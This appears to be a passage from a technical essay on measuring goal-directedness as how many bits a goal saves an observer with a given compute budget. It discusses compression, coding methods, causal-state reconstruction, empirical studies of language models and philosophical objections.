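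Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between a human and the Martian. A woman answers the phone and says, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early?" She asks the caller, who is bringing the boss to dinner, to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating many other events, including the car braking at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success without these calculations would look like magic to the Martian.

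McGregor and Chrisley object that the Martian in Dennett's contest can only calculate forwards from the present state. Such a Martian would be just as amazed by someone who watches a rock roll down a rugged slope, sees nothing it could get stuck on and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. The rock has no beliefs, so the Martian's amazement at a prediction isn't evidence that the predicted object has beliefs.

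The argument about the stockbroker is stronger. Suppose the observer watches 100 systems that have the same goal but different mechanisms, for 1,000 choices each. With the figures from the invented example, describing every mechanism takes 500,000 bits, while describing one shared planner and goal, plus the errors, takes about 63,000. The saving grows with each new system, and unlimited computation doesn't reduce it as long as the observer has to describe each mechanism separately.

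Dennett's Martians can see every particle. If the particles' states are among the observer's inputs, a simulation needs only the laws of physics and a way to read off the actions, so attributing a goal saves no bits. If they aren't, the simulation has to include the states, which take far too many bits. Wallace (2024) notes in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* that a full description of a box of fluid a few centimetres across takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. Someone who made a thousand choices a second for a century would make only about 3 × 10¹² of them, so a description of that size would always take more bits than it saved in predicting the choices. The Martians' success therefore depends on what they can see as well as what they can compute. An observer that sees only behaviour faces limits that more computation can't remove, and Bellot and colleagues derive such limits for predictions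 about new environments.

When every program is allowed as a device, a goal saves at most a constant number of bits, even for the 100 systems. If the Martians looked for the shortest description instead of simulating every particle, they would still find the pattern, in the form of a program that contains one planner and one goal. The definition would count this program as a device, but it would predict in the same way as the agent model. When only a constant saving remains, the difference between the two kinds of model has disappeared, but the regularity is still there.

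Whether the pattern then counts as real depends on the criterion. Dennett's requires only a description shorter than the full list. In the invented example, the goal and planner save 13,205 of the 20,000 bits at any budget that can run them, and a better simulation doesn't change that figure. Suñé and Martínez are stricter, counting a pattern as real only if ignoring it would leave the description of the data incomplete. A goal would seem to fail this test once the observer has an exact simulation. A saving of a few hundred bits wouldn't settle whether it passes, because the saving may reflect only the choice of programming language.

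On Wallace's version of Dennett's view, which doesn't count bits, a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. Physicists have derived much of fluid dynamics from the behaviour of atoms, but they still treat fluids as real because nobody could in practice calculate what fluids do without fluid dynamics. The same argument defends goals, but "in practice" makes it depend on the observer's budget again. For an unlimited observer, only the explanatory part of the argument still holds. The market would have responded in the same way to a different set of finger movements, and the Martians could confirm this by simulating them. Dennett's reply therefore shows that the pattern exists, but not that the Martians need it to predict anything.

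For human observers, the practical question is at what budget the measure starts to fall. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find patterns so much better that people will stop explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, except perhaps in daily life. He therefore expects a device to predict better than the goal at a budget within people's reach. Dennett agrees in *Real Patterns* that neuroscience must predict more in the limit, but he doubts that the extra accuracy will justify the computation.

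### One number, a range or a curve

A single number makes systems easy to compare, but it depends on the budget chosen. Suppose a second invented system has the same reflex table, a planner that is right 99% of the time, and a mechanism that takes 1,000 bits to describe and only ten times as long to run as the planner. Its advantage is about 16,500 bits between 10,000 and 100,000 steps and about −490 bits above that. It looks more goal-directed than the first system at 50,000 steps, but much less so at a million. Reporting each system's peak would rank the second one higher and hide how little computation an observer needs to predict it without referring to its goal.

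*Relative Abstracted Agency* proposes a different single number, the value to the observer of one more bit of information about the system's goal divided by the value of one more bit about its physical state. This ratio needs no list of models, but it fails when the observer already knows the goal. An observer who knows that a chess program's goal is to win gains nothing from more information about that goal, so the ratio is zero, even if the goal is the only thing that makes the program predictable.

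The range of budgets with a positive advantage shows how much computation an observer needs before a goal becomes useful, and how much it needs before the goal stops being useful. For the two invented systems, the ranges are 10,000 to 10 billion steps and 10,000 to 100,000 steps. But the range ignores the size of the advantage, so an advantage of one bit counts as much as one of 11,178 bits. The ends of the range can also be unreliable, because changing the programming language may shift the advantage by a few hundred bits. That makes no difference to the ends in these examples, but it could move them a long way on a curve that stays close to zero. It is safer to count only budgets where the advantage exceeds a stated margin, such as 1,000 bits.

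It is best to report the full curve of advantage against compute budget, along with the length of the record, the class of devices and what the observer knew in advance. A reasonable summary is the range of budgets where the advantage exceeds a chosen margin, together with the peak advantage in that range. If a decision requires a single number, it should be the advantage at the budget of whoever has to make the predictions. For example, a person with one minute to predict a chess program's next move needs the value for that minute, even if an observer with far more compute could predict the move well without considering the program's goal.

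## Estimating the measure from data

To draw the curve of advantage against compute for a real system, an observer needs the code lengths of the best device model and the best agent model at every budget. In general, nobody can calculate either length exactly, so every estimate depends on how well the observer searched for models.

### Why exact code lengths are out of reach

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but a time limit makes it computable in principle. One can find the time-bounded complexity of a string by running every program up to about the string's length for the allowed number of steps and taking the length of the shortest one that prints the string. A 100-bit string requires running about 2¹⁰⁰ programs.

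Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed that cryptography depends on whether a much faster method exists. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist exactly when, for some polynomial *p*, every polynomial-time algorithm gets time-bounded complexity wrong on at least one in *p*(*n*) strings of length *n*.

Half of the proof builds a one-way function from the hardness of the complexity problem. The function takes a program and a number *ℓ*, runs the first *ℓ* bits of the program for the allowed time, and outputs *ℓ* and the result. Reversing it means finding a program of length *ℓ* that prints a given string. Anyone able to do that could try *ℓ* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first *ℓ* that worked would be the string's complexity.

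The other half uses a one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator. The generator's outputs have short, fast programs and almost all truly random strings don't, so a quick way to compute complexity would tell them apart. But an ordinary generator's outputs are so rare that an algorithm could be right about nearly all strings and wrong about every output. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator whose outputs keep almost all the randomness of the seed, which makes them common enough that such an algorithm can't be wrong about all of them.

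Approximation doesn't avoid the problem. Always guessing that an *n*-bit string has no program shorter than itself is right to within *d* log *n* bits for all but about one string in *n^d*, and any fast algorithm that did noticeably better would break one-way functions. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) similarly shows that one-way functions exist exactly when some easily sampled source produces strings that no fast algorithm can compress almost optimally on average.

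These theorems concern random strings and specially chosen sources, so they don't show that a chess program's moves are hard to compress. But if one-way functions exist, as most cryptographers assume, no fast method finds the shortest description of every record.

### The difference of two upper bounds

Any fitted model gives a valid description of the record, so its code length is an upper bound on the best one. Let *D* and *G* be the best code lengths for devices and agents, and let *D̂* and *Ĝ* be the lengths the observer has found. The estimated advantage is then

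$$\hat D-\hat G=A_T+(\hat D-D)-(\hat G-G).$$

Neither error can be negative, but the observer doesn't know their sizes, so the estimate could be too high or too low. In the gridworld, an observer who tried only the 24-entry table would estimate the seeker's advantage at 294 bits, although the hundred-cell table reduces it to 198. An observer who had the larger table but guessed the wrong balloon would underestimate the advantage.

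A baseline of pure chance has no such error, because guessing evenly among *k* moves takes exactly log₂ *k* bits per move. If the observer fails to find the best goal, the estimated saving over chance can only be too low, so the algorithm for maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) still gives a lower bound when its search fails. But comparison with chance doesn't distinguish a goal-seeker from a reflex. A compromise is to compare against a class of devices small enough to search completely, such as 24-entry tables. The best such table lists the most common move in each context, so the observer can find *D* exactly for that class, and any error in the search for goals makes the estimated advantage over the tables too low.

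If the observer built the system, its known randomness gives a bound in the other direction. On average, no code can be shorter than the entropy of the moves. A seeker that slips on 5% of its moves has an entropy of 0.37 bits per move, or 73 bits over 200 moves. The hundred-cell table needs 273 bits, so no goal can have an average advantage of more than 200 bits. This method can show that an advantage is small, but not that it is positive. That would require proving that no device within the observer's computational budget does better, and nobody knows how to do that for most systems.

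### Coding a record while learning from it

*Prequential coding* gives an upper bound without listing a model's parameters. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of moves using the network's probabilities, and both sides then train their copies on that batch. The copies stay identical, so the receiver can decode the second batch with the updated network. This repeats until the end of the record. The total code length is the area under the training loss curve, provided each loss is measured before the network trains on that batch.

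The device mixture in the Bayesian agent test is a simple code of this kind. It gives a move the probability (*mᵢ* + 1)/(*m* + 4), where *mᵢ* counts how often that move has followed the same context and *m* counts how often the context has come up. If it has to learn the hundred-cell table from 2,000 faultless moves, 20 from each cell, it uses 10.8 bits per cell, or 1,079 bits in all, whereas stating the table in advance takes 200. A code that learns slowly can therefore make a simple device appear to need many more bits than it does.

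*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) divides the expected length of a prequential code into the entropy of the data, which remains even with perfect prediction, and the accumulated gap between the network's predictions and the true probabilities. When an agent predictor and a device predictor encode the same moves, the entropy is the same for both, so it cancels when one code length is subtracted from the other. The estimated advantage is then the area between their loss curves, adjusted for any goal or program encoded separately.

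To estimate how much of the total belongs to the model, researchers commonly subtract the final network's loss on the same data, which leaves the area between the curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues use this estimate for epiplexity, the length of the best model within a time limit, but they call it non-rigorous because it is a difference of two upper bounds and relies on *symmetry of information*. This rule says that describing two things together takes as many bits as describing one and then the other given the first. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Longpré and Mocas with showing that the rule fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. The advantage compares only totals, so it doesn't require separating out the model's share.

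### A code for the trained network

*Requential coding* gives a valid code for a trained network on its own. A teacher network learns from the real data, while a student learns only from samples that it generates itself:

1. The student proposes a series of random samples, using a random number generator whose seed the sender and receiver share.
2. The sender accepts one of them, by a rule that makes accepted samples follow the teacher's probabilities.
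3. The sender transmits the number of the accepted proposal, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

The receiver can rebuild the student from these numbers alone, without the teacher or the data. If *Q* stands for the teacher's probabilities and *P* for the student's, the expected cost of a step is at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+2\log_2\!\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\big)+5.21\ \text{bits}.$$

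The relative entropy KL(*Q*‖*P*) is the extra log loss from predicting the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities. With large batches, the other two terms hardly matter.

Suppose the teacher gives one of four moves a probability of 90%. An untrained student gives each move 25%, so the relative entropy is 1.37 bits, compared with 2 bits for encoding the move directly. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, the relative entropy is zero. A prequential code would still use an average of 0.63 bits per move, because it records which move occurred and even the teacher's probabilities don't fully predict that.

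Qiu and colleagues tested the method on networks with 100 million parameters, each trained on two billion tokens of text or images. The method used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding. Its complete code took less than 4 bits per parameter, while the prequential code was longer than a plain list of the parameters at 32 bits each. At equal loss, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones.

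The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to the length of a device model. In the Go example, if a better code halved the length of the network's copy, the copy would overtake the goal after 3.2 million moves instead of 6.4 million.

Requential coding also has drawbacks. Sending a network this way could take extremely long, because the number of proposals grows exponentially with the relative entropy. Researchers who need only the code length can sample directly from the teacher and add up the bits, which takes about 2.3 times as many arithmetic operations as ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues found this method 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding in practice. Their prequential estimates of model length were typically several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly, so they recommend the prequential estimate for rough comparisons.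 The requential code also describes the student, not the teacher, and it never gets shorter when the student forgets something.

### The best model at each compute level

Each code gives a single point, and a curve requires the best model at every budget. Finzi and colleagues measure compute in arithmetic operations. Training a network of *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and running it on a dataset of *M* tokens takes about 2*NM*. For each budget *T*, they try different sizes and amounts of training that satisfy

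$$6ND+2NM\le T,$$

and keep the shortest total code. With 10¹⁸ operations and 100 million tokens to encode, a network of 10 million parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens, but one of 100 million parameters can train on only 1.6 billion. The observer has to train both to learn which does better.

To estimate the advantage, the observer would do this twice, once for devices and once for agent models. The budget in *A_T* is a limit per prediction, so a network fits if 2*N* is at most *T*, however long its training took. An observer who has to train the network also needs the compute for training, which is larger, and a report of the results should give both the training compute and the compute per prediction.

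Neither of the two best code lengths can rise as the compute budget grows. If a measured code length rises, the search at the larger budget has failed, and the observer should keep the model found at the smaller budget.

### Causal states from a finite record

When a system has only a few possible actions, small automata can serve as devices instead of networks. Shalizi and Shalizi's *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* describes an algorithm for finding them, *Causal-State Splitting Reconstruction* (CSSR). It begins with a single state, as if the past made no difference, and then extends the histories it considers by one earlier symbol at a time. If a statistical test shows that a longer history changes the probabilities for the next symbol, the algorithm moves that history to a state with matching probabilities, or creates a new state if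 none matches. Finally, it splits states until the current state and the next symbol always determine the next state.

Shalizi and Shalizi prove that the algorithm finds the true causal states as the record grows, provided that the probabilities don't change over time, the number of states is finite, and some finite history leads to each state. Once the states are right, the prediction error falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the record's length, so a hundred times as much data gives a tenth of the error.

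Estimation is limited mainly by the length of history that the data can support. With *N* symbols and an entropy of *h* bits per symbol, estimates become unreliable for histories longer than about (log₂ *N*)/*h* symbols. For a process whose 1s come in blocks of even length, *h* is 2/3, so a million symbols support histories of nearly 30. In Go, the entropy can be as high as 8.5 bits per move, and at that rate a million moves support histories of only two. If a process requires longer histories than the data can support, neither CSSR nor any other procedure can recover its states from that data, according to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*.

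The user also has to choose a significance level, the probability that the test separates two histories that have the same future. If the level is high, the test can create states out of sampling noise, and if it is low, the test can miss small differences. *The Computational Structure of Spike Trains* (2010), on the firing of nerve cells, chooses the history length with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. *Temporal Memory in Repeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) describes the same trade-offs for astronomical data.

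Even with sensible settings, CSSR can return too many states. *Minimum Probabilistic Finite State Learning Problem on Finite Data Sets* (2015) gives an example with a short record, where the algorithm puts one history in the state that fits it best and ends up with more than the minimum of three states. Putting that history in a different state would have produced the minimum.

Pooling records can cause the opposite error. In *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity*, Garrone (2025) reconstructed causal states from a simulation of carers and the elderly people they looked after. The pooled data appeared to have no memory, but Garrone found some by modelling each pair separately, particularly in a variable for how walkable the surroundings were. An observer of several systems should therefore model each one separately before pooling their data.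 The results also depended on how Garrone turned numbers into symbols, because coarse categories can hide a pattern and fine ones can create a false one.

### Three attempts on AI systems

In 2024, Xu and Rivera extended their classifiers from random decision problems to a taxi game with 500 states. They trained 50 policies on rewards in about 1% of the states and 50 on rewards in every state, and the classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. As a control, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each of another set of policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. This should have made the taxi look less goal-directed, but the classifiers' ratings stayed about the same, so they had evidently learned to recognise something other than goal-directedness.

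Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, with a training signal from one token, ten tokens or all tokens in each text. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations put models fine-tuned on a different set of problems in the right order. This shows that activations contain information about how a model was trained, but a signal from few tokens is only a loose analogue of a distant goal. Xu and Rivera did not vary the observer's compute systematically, though in the decision problems they tried logistic regression and a small neural network, and the network did no better.

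Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues took a different approach in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They asked how much of its ability a model uses, and defined goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

where *R*_π is the model's result, *R*_random the result of random actions, and *R*_able the best result that its abilities allow. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. Two random blocks average 15 cm. If a model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm on average and its towers average 16.5, it scores 0.75.

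To estimate *R*_able, the researchers tested each skill alone, for example by asking for the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts using the errors they had observed. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height, to build such towers despite random disturbances, and to do so without knowing the heights.

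Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Longer conversations didn't fully explain the drop, and telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models' ranking was similar across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about them. But all eight models date from early 2025 or before, and the method relies on the assumption that a short task shows a model's full ability. Everitt and colleagues' measure doesn't include an observer who makes predictions, so they did not vary an observer's compute.

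Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with *probes*, small networks trained to read information from a model's internal activations. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in 300 grids, ten times each. It chose good moves less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. A predictor given only the official goal would have missed that pattern.

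One probe reconstructed the model's map of the grid, with about 70% of squares correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence is weaker than the 58% implies, because two of the four moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal, so many moves would be right even on a badly wrong map. In the most maze-like grids, where fewer moves lead towards the goal, the figure was 37%. Overall, more of the model's moves were also right on the real grid than on the reconstructed map.

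Another set of probes came closest to varying the observer's compute. Arghal and colleagues trained decoders with one, two and four layers to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activations. Using activations from after the model had reasoned, the one-layer decoder predicted the next move 51% of the time and the two-layer decoder 66%, compared with 25% for chance. The four-layer decoder did not consistently improve on the two-layer one. The researchers varied the size to check that the decoders weren't solving the grids themselves. They did not compare agent and device predictions at each size, so the results don't show how the predictive advantage of assuming a goal changes with compute.

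### An experiment with players of known design

A direct test would compare agent and device predictors at several compute levels on systems whose design the experimenter knows. Connect Four would be a suitable game. Players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, and the first to line up four wins. Guessing uniformly among the seven columns gives a log loss of 2.8 bits per move, and the experimenter can easily control how much compute a planner uses by setting how many moves it looks ahead.

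The experimenter would build five players, each of which replaces 5% of its moves with random ones:

- a planner that searches six moves ahead for a win;
- the same planner with the goal of making its opponent line up four;
- a simple reflex player that puts its disc on top of the opponent's last one;
- a complicated reflex player that picks a column from a large random table of local patterns;
- a player that picks columns with a pseudorandom function and a secret key.

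The complicated reflex player is the most important control, because it is hard to describe but has no goal. Without it, the measure might appear to detect goal-directedness when it was only detecting complexity.

Each agent predictor would be a planner with a search depth, a rationality parameter and a goal from a list fixed in advance. Each device predictor would be a network that maps the position directly to a probability for each column. Both kinds would encode the same two million moves prequentially. If evaluating a position takes 100 operations, the budgets match as follows.

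| Moves searched ahead | Positions | Operations per prediction | Parameters of a network with the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 million | 6 million |
| 8 | 5.8 million | 580 million | 290 million |

For the two planners, the advantage should be small at low budgets, rise until the agent predictor can search six moves ahead, and fall once the networks are large enough to imitate the search. It should never be clearly positive for the reflex players, and it should stay near zero for the player with the key. The entropy of each player's moves, which the experimenter also knows, limits how large the advantage can be for that player.

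Several results would count against the measure. The clearest would be a reflex player with as large an advantage as a planner, even after the device networks had been carefully trained. Another would be a planner whose moves take hardly more bits to encode when the predictor assumes the wrong goal, since the saving would then come from the planner's other settings. The measure would also be in doubt if the ranking of the players changed with the type of network, or if the advantage kept shrinking as the experimenter trained the devices more carefully. The estimate would then reflect the experimenter's skill more than the player's behaviour.

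A stricter test would be to train the predictors on a board with seven columns and have them predict the same players on one with nine. If the goal captures something that the devices miss, the agent predictor should lose less accuracy than the networks when predicting the planners on the wider board. In general, a failure on this test could mean that the system had unexpected beliefs about its new surroundings, but here the experimenter built the players and knows what they assume.

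If the planners' advantage stayed about the same from the smallest compute budget to the largest, a goal might still help with prediction, but there would be little reason to include the budget in the measure.

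## Whether a measure that depends on the observer measures the system

Two observers with different budgets can calculate different advantages for the same system, and both can be right. This raises the question of whether the number describes the system at all. Some researchers hold that agency always depends on a frame of reference, and others hold that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Still others look for goal-directedness in a system's internal structure, which should not depend on an observer's limits.

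### Four properties and the choices behind them

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from a common definition: a system has agency if it has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, originates its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. The paper argues that an observer can't establish any of these properties without first making some choice.

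The boundary between an agent and its environment can usually be drawn in several places. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, a learning algorithm that runs on a neural network might be taken to include every layer and the random number generator, or only the last few layers, and its optimal policy can depend on which parts are included.

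A bird originates its own movement when it flaps its wings, but a wall doesn't when a wrecking ball knocks it over. Abel and colleagues turn to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) for a general test, but its result can depend on the variables in the observer's model.

An observer can too easily attribute goals to a system. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° might have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs some principle for excluding these goals, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction. Adaptation raises a similar problem. A fixed policy changes its action when its input changes but never changes the rule that connects them, so whether it adapts depends on whether the observer counts a change in action as adaptation.

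These examples show that an observer has to make choices. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow, because two boundaries can both be plausible while a third is useless. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might help to select a frame, and their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof. The advantage at budget *T* is one way to make their third choice precise, since by this measure a goal is meaningful only if it saves bits for an observer with that budget.

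*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different worry. If a system needs an outside agent to draw its boundary, that agent needs another to draw its own, and so on forever. The regress doesn't arise for this measure, because the observer is a program with a limit on its running time, and it can calculate code lengths without being an agent.

### Cheese, stones and black holes

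Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They argue partly from variations on the mouse-and-cheese example used to illustrate maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's behavior.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that every strategy is optimal in a grid without cheese, so any system counts as directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG gives every policy in such a grid a score of zero. They acknowledge this in a footnote, but object that zero is also the highest score available there, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That seems harmless if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest, because a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

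Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already handle a stone that can't move. It does if the stone has no options or its options affect nothing. But suppose the observer lists three options (left, right and stay), puts cheese on the left or right, and scores +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The stone always stays, so it never gets the cheese. The most random policy that never gets the cheese chooses evenly between staying and moving away from it. This policy gives the stone's behaviour a probability of one half, compared with one third if all three options are equally likely. The stone's MEG is therefore log 1.5, or 0.41 nats, as if it were avoiding the cheese. This objection is stronger than Rajcic and Søgaard's, but it doesn't affect the advantage at budget *T*, because "always stay" is a very short device model that predicts the stone perfectly.

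In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. If utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, all policies again do equally well and MEG is zero. If utility also depends on how soon the mouse arrives, its moves may matter and the score can be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how one models the situation, but the two models describe different goals.

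The granularity of goals is a more serious problem. A mouse might want cheese, this particular cheese, or any food at all. If the same moves serve all three goals throughout the record, the goals predict equally well and MEG can't distinguish them. A penalty on description length favours the goal with the shortest description, but that may not be the right one. New trials can separate some of these goals. If a mouse that has met only cheddar now meets brie and approaches it in nine trials out of ten, "wants cheese" saves about 5 bits over "wants cheddar", because a mouse that wants only cheddar has no reason to move toward brie or away from it. But no finite set of trials rules out every finer distinction, so an observer can know that some goal in a group predicts well without knowing which one the system has.

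The hardest example for MEG involves two mice. Each can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard draw the situation as a graph with cycles, but MEG is defined only for graphs without cycles. The cycles arise partly because their mice move simultaneously but also see each other's current decisions. If each saw only the other's previous move, the graph would have no cycles. But each mouse's best policy would still depend on the other's, and the calculations that game theorists use for such cases grow exponentially.

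Rajcic and Søgaard cite evidence that people reason about each other's reasoning only two or three levels deep. An observer could set a compute budget that limits its planner to a similar depth, then test the planner's predictions without having to solve the whole game. The result would depend on the budget, but the observer could calculate it.

### Two ways to open a thousand safes

Examining a system's internal structure may not avoid these choices. Each of the safes discussed earlier has a 40-bit combination and displays a scrambled version of it. One system searches internally for a combination that matches the display. Another has a list of the combinations for 1,000 safes, which takes about 40,000 bits. Both open all 1,000 safes at the first attempt.

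The advantage at any budget depends only on the inputs and the moves, so it is identical for the two systems. Yet many people would say that only the searcher is trying to open the safes, while the other system replays answers from a list. The searcher can also open a safe whose combination isn't on the list, which the other system can't do. Someone had to obtain the listed combinations, perhaps by searching for them, so a planner may have helped produce the list.

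Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) takes up a question from Scott Garrabrant: "does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?" Altair takes the architecture to consist of a model of the world, a planner that predicts the results of possible actions, and a representation of what the system values. The behaviour is good performance across many environments. A narrow set wouldn't be enough, because the simple rule "stay against the left wall" solves every maze without loops.

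A large enough lookup table can match any behaviour for a limited time, but it needs an entry for every sequence of observations. With four possible observations at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 steps and 10²⁴ of 40. Altair therefore limits the description length of the policies. The hoped-for theorem would provide a function *f* such that

$$\text{structure}(\pi)\ge f(t,\delta,\ell)$$

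for every policy π that takes at most *ℓ* bits to describe and, after *t* steps, falls short of ideal performance by at most δ. As *t* grows, δ shrinks and *ℓ* falls towards the length of an ideal agent, *f* should approach 1, the value for a full agent. Altair says that this isn't yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined the degree of agent structure. A proof that some policies perform perfectly without any such structure would be just as interesting.

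For policies that are finite automata, one can prove a much weaker result. Suppose the set of environments and goals keeps growing, and performance is the expected total number of goals the policy achieves. Once a finite table with one default action for unlisted inputs runs out of entries, it does no better on new goals than a policy that always takes the default action. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every constant policy, it can't be such a table, so at least two of its actions must each be responses to infinitely many inputs. A finite automaton can do this only by passing through loops that lead to different actions. But a two-state automaton that alternates between two actions also has such a loop, so the proof rules out a finite table without showing that the policy contains a model, a planner or a goal.

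### World models recovered from behaviour

Other theorems concern the world model, one component of Altair's structure. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues show how to reconstruct an approximate model of the environment from the policy of an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't fully observe their environment.

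Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version that requires good performance only on average. The agent has to bet on whether an action will lead to a particular state at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or more than *k* times. If the true probability is 70% and *n* is 100, a competent agent bets on "more" when *k* is well below 70 and on "at most" when *k* is well above it. The point at which it switches reveals the probability. With one choice of constants, the average error is at most about

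$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt n}+1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

plus a term that shrinks like 1/*n*, where δ̄ is the average share of achievable success that the agent loses. With 10,000 attempts and a loss of 2%, the error is at most about five percentage points.

These theorems don't distinguish the searcher from a table. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the earlier proofs obtain the world model by giving the agent different tasks and seeing which policies it adopts. A sufficiently large table of tasks and actions would yield the same model. The experimenter also supplies the goals, so the theorems show what a competent agent must know but not what it wants. Their conclusions are also limited to what is tested. Nayebi notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that outside the range where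 an agent is competent, different world models can make the same policy look competent.

Ruffini (2025) argues in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that if the output of a world is much simpler with a regulator than without it, the regulator and the world probably have a lot of information in common. This seems too strong. Suppose a machine produces a million random bits unless someone holds down its off switch. A regulator that always holds down the switch makes the output extremely simple, but contains almost no information about the machine. Ruffini's bound gives this pair a tiny probability, but every machine that could have produced those million bits has a similarly tiny probability, so the bound doesn't favour a better-informed regulator.

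### Changing the world to test the system

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In their main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It moves as intended with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time. If experimenters change the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will switch to choosing left if it is an agent.

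The test can also separate ends from means. The experimenters can make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, then change how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues criticise the compression approach of Orseau and colleagues on two grounds. First, a measure based only on what a system does might mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, even though it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Second, a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice leaves nothing to compress. The rock isn't a problem for the advantage at budget *T*, because "stay put" describes it as well as any goal. The second criticism applies, since a goal can save at most one bit on a single yes-or-no choice. Repeating the choice under changed conditions would give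 the observer a longer record from which to calculate the advantage.

The same change would distinguish the list of combinations from the searcher. If someone resets the safes, the searcher still opens them, but the list fails. If the list's maker updates it, however, the list and its maker together adapt. Kenton and colleagues accept this for thermostats. They count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known that its heater would cool the room. Similarly, they usually count the training of an AI system as an agent, but not the fixed policy that results.

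Kenton and colleagues prove that their method is correct when agents respond optimally to every change and certain other conditions hold, but its result depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out the outcome the system values, the method labels the causes of that outcome as the goal. The level of detail also matters. In one common design for learning systems, an "actor" chooses actions using reward predictions from a "critic". A detailed model of this design contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser and equally accurate model contains a single agent that seeks reward.

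Looking inside the system doesn't remove the need for interpretation either. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo ascribe beliefs and goals to a machine's internal states, regardless of how the machine came about. Under their definition, even a machine without outputs can be interpreted as acting on an imagined world. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers failed to identify a network's task from its weights. The networks only sorted data points, so this is weak evidence about goals, but it shows that a system's purpose isn't always easy to find from its weights.

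### A fact within a frame

A defender of the budgeted measure can compare it to velocity. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both are facts about the passenger. Similarly, once someone fixes the system, the record, the budget, the programming language and the classes of models, the advantage has one value, whatever anyone thinks of the system. Under the same settings, a stone and a seeker get different values because they behave differently.

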